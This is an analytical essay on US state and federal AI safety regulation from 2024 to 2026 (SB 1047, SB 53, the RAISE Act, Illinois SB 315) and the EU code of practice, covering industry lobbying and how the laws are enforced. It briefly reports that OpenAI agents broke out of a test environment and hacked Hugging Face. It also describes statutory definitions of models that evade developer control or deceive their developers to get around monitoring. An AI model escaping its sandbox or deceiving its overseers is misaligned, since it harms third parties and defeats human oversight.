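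He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted that it would. He pointed out that California had passed its own data privacy law, without which Californians would have had no protection for their data. He rejected the warning that companies would leave, since the bill covered any developer that did business in California, wherever its headquarters were. On national security, he cited endorsements from a retired Air Force general, Jack Shanahan, and a former assistant secretary of defense, Andrew Weber. In his view, the bill held large developers to "what they've already committed to doing".

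DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers had written a letter accusing the company of inconsistency, because Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and OpenAI was now opposing an actual bill.

### Was OpenAI inconsistent?

The former employees had a reasonable case. SB 1047 required tests and audits but not a license, so it would have restricted OpenAI less than the scheme Altman had recommended to the Senate in May 2023. It also followed his advice to exempt smaller developers and use computing power as a threshold.

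OpenAI's best defence is that Altman had been advising Congress about a national agency, and supporting one does not commit a company to accepting different rules in every state. The point about expertise also has some merit, because testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge that California's attorney general does not have.

The bill already partly addressed both arguments. It required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it. OpenAI could have accepted it as a temporary measure while still pressing for a national law. But the company would have had to pay to comply with the state rules in the meantime, and it might have expected other states to pass their own.

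In its letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. It said one backed the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources and the third funded AI education. None of these aims would require a developer to test a model or hold back a dangerous one. OpenAI also supported President Biden's executive order, which required companies to share test results for the most powerful models with the government. So it accepted some binding federal duties, but in the letter it did not propose a national version of the duties it opposed in California.

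Opposing SB 1047 was therefore compatible with wanting federal regulation, but hard to reconcile with Altman's urgent call for strict regulation in his testimony. Legally, it was at most a change in policy position.

The charge fits Anthropic less well. It opposed one draft but said in advance which changes would win its support, and it became more favourable when it got many of them. Critics could still fault it for helping to weaken the bill.

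### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

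These objections are difficult to satisfy together. Covering smaller models would have extended the bill to the start-ups its opponents wanted to protect. A general-purpose model is also hard to judge by its use, because it has no single use. A supporter, writing on the blog thezvi, answered that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. He had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before the veto.

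In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom then set up a working group of experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener drew on its findings for his next bill, SB 53, as KQED reported.

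## 2025: companies oppose pre-approval and state regulation

Donald Trump returned to the White House less than four months after Newsom's veto, and on his first day he repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. His administration also cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. The requirement was one of the few binding federal duties OpenAI had supported while opposing SB 1047. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 8,700 submissions, TechTarget reported.

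### What the companies asked the White House for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed that companies could volunteer to work with the Commerce Department on testing and keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

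He justified this by citing 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. That number overstates the problem OpenAI's request would address, because "AI-related" bills can cover anything from deepfakes to hiring, while OpenAI asked for preemption only of rules on frontier model security. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 almost six months earlier.

He also argued that state laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He called the federal partnership "purely voluntary". The submission repeated the objection to state rules from OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 but did not propose mandatory federal testing in their place.

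Anthropic (2025) instead asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tested models under voluntary agreements, and to build its own ability to evaluate any powerful model for national security risks. The company wrote that if the evidence showed critical risks, developers like itself "should be required" to test for them. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become noticeably better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also asked for tighter export controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China.

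Google joined OpenAI in asking for preemption, urging the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget. Axios (2025) noted that Google preferred that the government apply existing regulations to particular uses of AI rather than pass new laws. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* adds that Google opposed making developers responsible for misuse by customers and requiring disclosures that would reveal trade secrets. Freeing developers from responsibility for misuse would remove the threat of liability on which Anthropic's 2024 proposal to California had relied.

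Meta spent most of its submission defending open models, which anyone can download and modify. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Meta warned against export controls on these models, arguing that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would then set the world's standard. Meta also asked the president to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use.

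Platformer found the word "safety" once each in the OpenAI and Google submissions and nowhere in Meta's. Its count for OpenAI is slightly too low, because Lehane used the word both in the name of the AI Safety Institute and when he asked officials to encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" abroad. Still, the three companies rarely used the word, and even Anthropic presented its concerns mainly as matters of national security.

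The administration published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing but said that transparency standards for developers were still a crucial next step.

### The hearing of 8 May 2025

Altman appeared at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing, "Winning the AI Race", with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD; and Michael Intrator, the head of the data centre company CoreWeave. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), concentrated on chips, energy and data centres. He wrote one short paragraph on safety, saying that OpenAI tests its models relentlessly, and did not ask for any regulation.

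The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, blamed European rules for Europe's weak technology sector and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported similar rules in America. Later, after several senators had spoken in favour of technical standards, he said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. Both chambers of California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which required no approval from the state, but Cruz called it a "California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had been overwhelmingly defeated.

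Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that a leading model needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of these would push people towards products made elsewhere. Smith also warned against pre-approval, including by the states.

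Lima-Strong wrote in introducing the transcript that Altman had rejected proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about a stricter requirement, that the government approve those systems. A law can require developers to test a model without requiring them to get permission to release it, and nobody asked Altman directly about a law like that. However, Cruz had just cited SB 1047 as an example of what he meant, so listeners could easily have taken Altman's answer to cover both kinds of requirement.

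Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later told Cruz that he was nervous about standards "being set too early", but was content for a government body to adopt standards after the industry had worked them out.

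Altman was firmer on state laws. When Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, asked how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness, he said it would be "quite bad" because he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. He preferred a single federal framework with a "light touch". Lummis invited the other witnesses to disagree, and none did.

### How the senators reacted

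Democrats did not defend licensing. Brian Schatz, who had written to Altman about OpenAI's safety promises the year before, said nobody on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. He asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He added that people want to board an airplane without having to do the safety testing themselves. The comparison was awkward because an airliner needs government certification before it can carry passengers, and Altman had cited air travel as a model for licensing in 2023.

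Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota got Altman to agree that regulation should depend on the level of risk. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked about voluntary tests by independent evaluators, and Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico promoted a bill to improve the government's own ability to test AI.

Edward Markey of Massachusetts objected most strongly. He said Altman had recently argued that the government should respond quickly as problems emerged rather than write privacy rules for AI in advance. Markey wanted companies to remove bias from their algorithms before releasing them, because biased systems were already affecting mortgages and job applications.

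Some Republicans were less hostile to regulation than Cruz. Bernie Moreno of Ohio wanted rules to protect children and asked Altman to commit his staff to working on them, and Altman agreed. Todd Young of Indiana worried that other countries would write the standards if the United States did not. But no senator asked Altman why he no longer wanted the licensing agency he had recommended two years earlier. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential.

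### What changed between the two hearings

| Subject | Altman in 2023 | Altman in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | A federal agency should license models above a capability threshold | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | The government should set tests that a model must pass | Industry should develop standards first, and government may then adopt them |
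| Outside checks | Independent audits should be required | External testing is valuable, with no request to require it |
| Level of government | A national agency | One light federal framework instead of many state ones |
| Arrival of artificial general intelligence | Might take a long time | OpenAI is confident of reaching it during Trump's term |
| Other countries | Common safety standards | The widest possible use of American technology |

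His support for federal rather than state action is consistent with what he said in 2023 and what OpenAI said about SB 1047. He still accepted in principle that AI needs some regulation and that outsiders can find faults a developer misses.

The reversal on licensing is harder to explain. In 2023 Altman wanted licenses once systems approached artificial general intelligence, and in 2025 he wrote that such systems would arrive within four years. By his own earlier standard, preparing a licensing scheme had become more urgent.

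At the hearing, Altman did not distinguish the European-style process Cruz asked about from a narrower license that he might still accept. When Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman complained about a long process "before a model can go out", which any licensing scheme would share.

### The moratorium on state laws

Cruz ended the hearing by asking the witnesses whether they would support "a 10 year learning period" during which states could not issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant but that one federal approach "sounds great to me". Smith said many details still had to be settled.

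Within days, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill. It barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. An ordinary state law against deceptive advertising would probably have survived, but a law aimed at AI developers, like SB 1047, would not. The moratorium created no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

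The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The Senate considered the bill under reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund, linked to an existing broadband programme, would have to refrain from enforcing their AI laws.

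David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, supported the moratorium, as did Andreessen Horowitz. Opponents included 40 attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also publicly opposed it in June. He thought ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and wanted Congress to require developers to disclose how they test and manage risks.

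Marsha Blackburn was the decisive senator. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the provision with exceptions for such laws and for child safety, then decided that the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

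Senators were less opposed to preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that by August, after five states had passed significant AI-related laws, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to try again to block state AI rules. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

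### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, saying that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened some states' broadband funding. He asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the FTC to consider whether federal rules could override state ones, and told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

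A president can give these instructions to federal agencies, but he cannot repeal a state law. A state law stays in force until the state's legislature repeals it, a court blocks it, or it is displaced by a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to issue. OpenAI knew this when it asked for preemption. Lehane had noted in a footnote that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress".

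The task force therefore needs some other legal ground. It can argue that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, but Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. It can also argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate trade, but that became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. An AI company might do better with a free speech claim against a law that forces it to disclose information, though its success would depend on what the law makes it disclose.

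The FCC opened an inquiry in September 2025 that raised the possibility of preempting state AI rules. A filing published by the California Attorney General urged the FCC to "stand down" and let Congress decide first. It warned that such a broad preemption power could even stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of AI-invented citations.

Threatening to withhold grants from states may be more effective than suing them. States could challenge new conditions on money that Congress has already granted, but a case takes time, and a governor may need the funds for rural broadband. The order could therefore discourage a legislature from passing an AI law even if no court upheld the administration's position.

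### Political spending

In August 2025, supporters of light regulation also launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, in preparation for the 2026 elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future began with commitments of more than $100 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, so the donation is evidence of his views and not an act by OpenAI. Meta set up separate committees to spend on state elections.

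Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. The group favours transparency rules for developers and opposes overriding state laws without a serious federal standard. Anthropic was spending money to elect legislators who might regulate it, but the rules it supported were close to what it already did voluntarily, so complying would cost it less than a competitor with weaker practices.

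The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first public target. Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, the group promised to spend millions against him. Some of its advertising attacked his former job at the data company Palantir and that company's work for immigration enforcement, rather than his AI bill. This suggests the group did not expect Democratic voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI. The campaign could still serve as a warning to other legislators, since few can easily withstand millions in hostile advertising. Bores used the attacks to raise money and publicise his bill, and committees linked to Public First supported him.

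### Explanations for the shift

The companies most often explained their position by citing competition with China. In January 2025 DeepSeek had released R1, a free model. Lehane said R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but was proof that the American lead was narrowing. Altman told Cruz that the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", but when Cruz asked later in the same hearing how important DeepSeek was, Altman called it "not a huge deal".

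The timing also makes China less likely to be the main cause. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 five months before DeepSeek released R1, and Platformer argued that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. A close race also doesn't necessarily justify fewer rules. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, and used this to argue that the government should test more models, both foreign and domestic.

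The change of administration fits the timing of the 2025 statements better. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The White House then asked companies for ideas for preventing burdensome requirements, and Cruz mocked firms that had supported regulation. A company that needed permits, power stations and export licences from this government had good reason to talk about growth. Companies may therefore have changed their tone for political reasons without changing their private views. The change of administration does not explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which came under Biden.

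The complaint about conflicting state rules has some merit, since legislatures were introducing hundreds of bills and a few had become law. Meeting different testing or reporting rules in every state would be expensive for a company that sells one model nationwide. Yet none of the four witnesses in May named two state laws that a developer could not obey at the same time. A strong federal statute would also have solved the problem, so OpenAI must have had another reason for preferring a voluntary federal scheme.

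Commercial interest is the most likely reason for OpenAI's change of position, although the evidence is circumstantial. By May 2025 more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI was promoting Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. Goldman reported that nearly a fifth of OpenAI's staff worked in sales, while about half of those who had once worked on long-term risks had left by the previous summer. A delay before each release would have cost OpenAI far more in 2025 than in early 2023.

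But commercial interest can explain almost any position, including support for licensing in 2023 and opposition to it in 2025. Altman said experience had made him more afraid of excessive regulation, which is compatible with a commercial motive. The only example he gave the senators of what had changed his mind was the delays in Europe.

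## 2025 and 2026: laws that bind companies to the safety frameworks they publish

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. In his signing statement, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*.

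SB 53 omits the parts of SB 1047 that companies had resisted most. It doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model, require a shutdown mechanism or specify how courts should assign liability after a catastrophe. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

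The law still requires each large developer to have a safety framework, and it makes breaking that framework illegal.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "frontier developer" that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. SB 1047 had the same threshold. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

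SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
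- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that harmed many users one at a time would probably fall outside this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The company chooses its own tests and thresholds, but once it publishes them, following them is a legal duty rather than a voluntary commitment.

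The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company. A developer may use a new model for months before releasing it, and the model could do harm during that time if it escaped the developer's controls.

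A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It may put all this in the system card it would have published anyway.

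Every three months, the company sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The company may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

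An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the spokesman of Harrow, the invented developer, announces that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon. The exception probably protects him if he relied on a careful laboratory report that later proved wrong, but it might not if he sincerely believed the claim without ever asking for the test results. Under the perjury statute, by contrast, his sincere belief would be a complete defence.

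Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The law doesn't say how to count violations, so it is unclear whether skipping the same test on three models would count as one violation or three.

The penalty section also covers only large developers, although the duty to report incidents and the first of the two bans on false statements apply to smaller ones too. To punish a smaller developer, the attorney general would need another law, such as the state's consumer protection statutes, which SB 53 leaves in force. A watchdog group alleged the first breach in early 2026. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its safety statements.

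### The rule on changing a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

A company does not need permission to change its published safety framework, and the new version can be weaker than the old one. The company also does not have to give advance notice, so a change might take effect up to a month before the public learns of it. During that time, customers could be relying on a safeguard that the company has already dropped.

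But the company has to give a reason in writing, and the ban on misleading statements about risk management applies to that reason. If Harrow says it dropped a test because the test no longer worked, an investigator can look for internal messages showing that it actually dropped the test to meet a launch date. Before SB 53, a company could replace its framework without explaining why.

### A skipped test and a deleted promise

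Suppose Harrow has annual revenue of $2 billion and trains a model above the threshold. In its published framework, Harrow promises that before it releases any new model, outside experts will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. On 2 March 2026 it releases a model that no outsider has tested, because the experts needed three more weeks. On 12 March it deletes the promise from its website without comment.

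The release on 2 March breaks the law because the promise was still in the framework on that day. The attorney general does not have to prove that the model hurt anyone, that a customer read the promise or that Harrow never meant to keep it. The last point matters most because the need to prove that intention makes promissory fraud so hard to establish.

Harrow also has to publish its transparency report by 2 March and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If it admits that they did not test the model for biological risks, it complies with the reporting duty but gives the attorney general evidence of the skipped test. Claiming that they did would be a false statement, which is a separate violation. Omitting the subject would make the report incomplete, which the attorney general can also penalise.

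Deleting the promise on 12 March is legal in itself, but it is almost certainly a material modification, so Harrow must publish the new version and its reasons by 11 April. If it never explains the change, it commits another violation. The new version does not excuse a release ten days earlier. If its transparency report was also false, Harrow would have committed at least three violations and could owe $3 million.

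The result would have been different if Harrow had changed its framework first. It could have removed the promise on 1 March, released the model the next day without the test, and published its reasons by 31 March. This would not have broken SB 53 if the reasons were honest, even if they were poor. Harrow could have written that it now considered its own tests sufficient, and the statute gives the attorney general no power to reject that explanation as unconvincing.

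SB 53 therefore penalises companies for breaking a commitment but allows them to revise it. A company that plans to skip a test can avoid the penalty by changing its framework the day before, though it must then explain the change publicly.

### Incident reports and employees who speak up

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Anthropic had asked for the same deadline in SB 1047. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

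The definition of such an incident is narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident without such harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

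In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told the outlet that Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill. A law meant to give officials early warning is less useful if it mostly requires reports after someone has been hurt. Stricter deadlines wouldn't solve this, because they would apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

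Companies' incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The exemption protects details that a hacker could use, but it also means a customer may never learn which company had an incident.

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

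Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. They must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

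However, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A sales engineer at Harrow who overheard that nobody had run the tests would not qualify.

She would still have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of any state statute, and SB 53 preserves that right. Since skipping a promised test is now a violation, she could safely report it to the state. But if the company had followed its framework and she still believed a model was dangerous, the general law might not help her, because no one would have broken a rule.

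### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. New York added an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, whereas California divides that work between its emergency office and its attorney general.

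Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
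|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower provisions | For staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the act | Anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation |

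Sources disagree on the last row. Mondaq lists whistleblower protection among the duties in all three states, but CSIS, which compared the texts provision by provision, found none in the RAISE Act. Employees in New York can still rely on the state's general labour law.

In Illinois, an auditor will check each year whether a company has complied with its safety framework. The company publishes a redacted summary and sends the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The auditor can ask to see test results, whereas an enforcer in California may learn that a company skipped a test only if the company admits it or an employee reports it. A company with a weak framework could still pass the Illinois audit, because the auditor checks only compliance.

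The Illinois ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance starts in January 2027, a year before the state requires companies to publish a framework. This gap may matter little, because any company large enough to be covered will probably already have published one under California law.

Other states have considered similar rules. A Michigan bill, which was far from passing in mid-2026, would also require independent audits, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional. Connecticut adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to a summary of a blog post by Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

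### Which companies supported the state laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company would have preferred federal rules but argued that AI development would continue whether or not Washington agreed on them. It also liked that the bill relied on disclosure and did not prescribe technical methods. Anthropic had proposed a similar system in 2024, but SB 53 goes further by letting the attorney general penalise a company for breaking its own framework even if no one has been harmed.

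OpenAI was more cautious. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as OpenAI had. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal standard, but only for incident reporting. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks state law.

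By August 2026 OpenAI supported SB 53 and wanted it strengthened. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed a different bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the new position a "surprising 180" but wrongly said that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, before Wiener introduced it in January 2025. On SB 53, OpenAI moved from seeking a way around the state's requirements to asking for more of them. It made this change after the Hugging Face attack, when it had an obvious reason to show that it took the problem seriously.

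Andreessen Horowitz continued to object. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published on the firm's website in September 2025, said that bills like those in California and New York risked violating the Constitution. It argued that the bills imposed costs across the country that far outweighed their local benefits, and that Congress's failure to act did not entitle states to fill the gap. The firm invests in AI companies, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its argument is weaker against the final laws than it would have been against SB 1047, because large developers already wrote safety frameworks voluntarily and the added cost of publishing them is fairly small.

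In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the version that Hochul signed, while still asking Congress for a national law.

Mondaq reports that OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. The three laws are so similar that one framework can largely satisfy them all, which may have eased Altman's worry about 50 sets of state rules. OpenAI described the three laws as the beginning of a "de facto national framework".

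The content of the laws also helps explain why the industry supported them. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. A large developer can support such a law without changing much of what it does, and its competitors then have to meet the same standard. In some areas, the laws require more than companies had offered. For example, Anthropic's 2025 proposal for legislation lacked the security measures that every other framework in the CSIS comparison contained.

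Companies have continued to seek a federal law that would replace parts of the state ones. In autumn 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal policy work, defended common national rules for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on whistleblowers, child protection and liability, but such a bill would displace most of SB 53's main duties. Cimino said Anthropic would accept this only in exchange for a strong federal standard. thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard.

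### The European route

The European Union's AI Act sets safety duties itself and lets companies use a framework to show they comply. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate smaller models. CSIS notes that the European rules cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights,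 than any American state law.

Independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to explain what these duties involve, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the act apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply, while other companies must show this in some other way.

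The safety and security chapter requires a framework much like the one in SB 53, but with closer supervision. The company must give the Commission's AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. Each update must include a record of how and why the framework changed. The company generally has to use outside evaluators as well as its own, unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market or it can't find qualified evaluators. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is injured, whereas SB 53 often doesn't require them to report such a breach.

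Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to find another way to show that it complies with the act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta had signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, but no regulator could use either pledge to judge whether a company was complying with a law.

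OpenAI lobbied over the high-risk label in 2022 and got the outcome it wanted. But the final act included separate duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI accepted the code that explains them.

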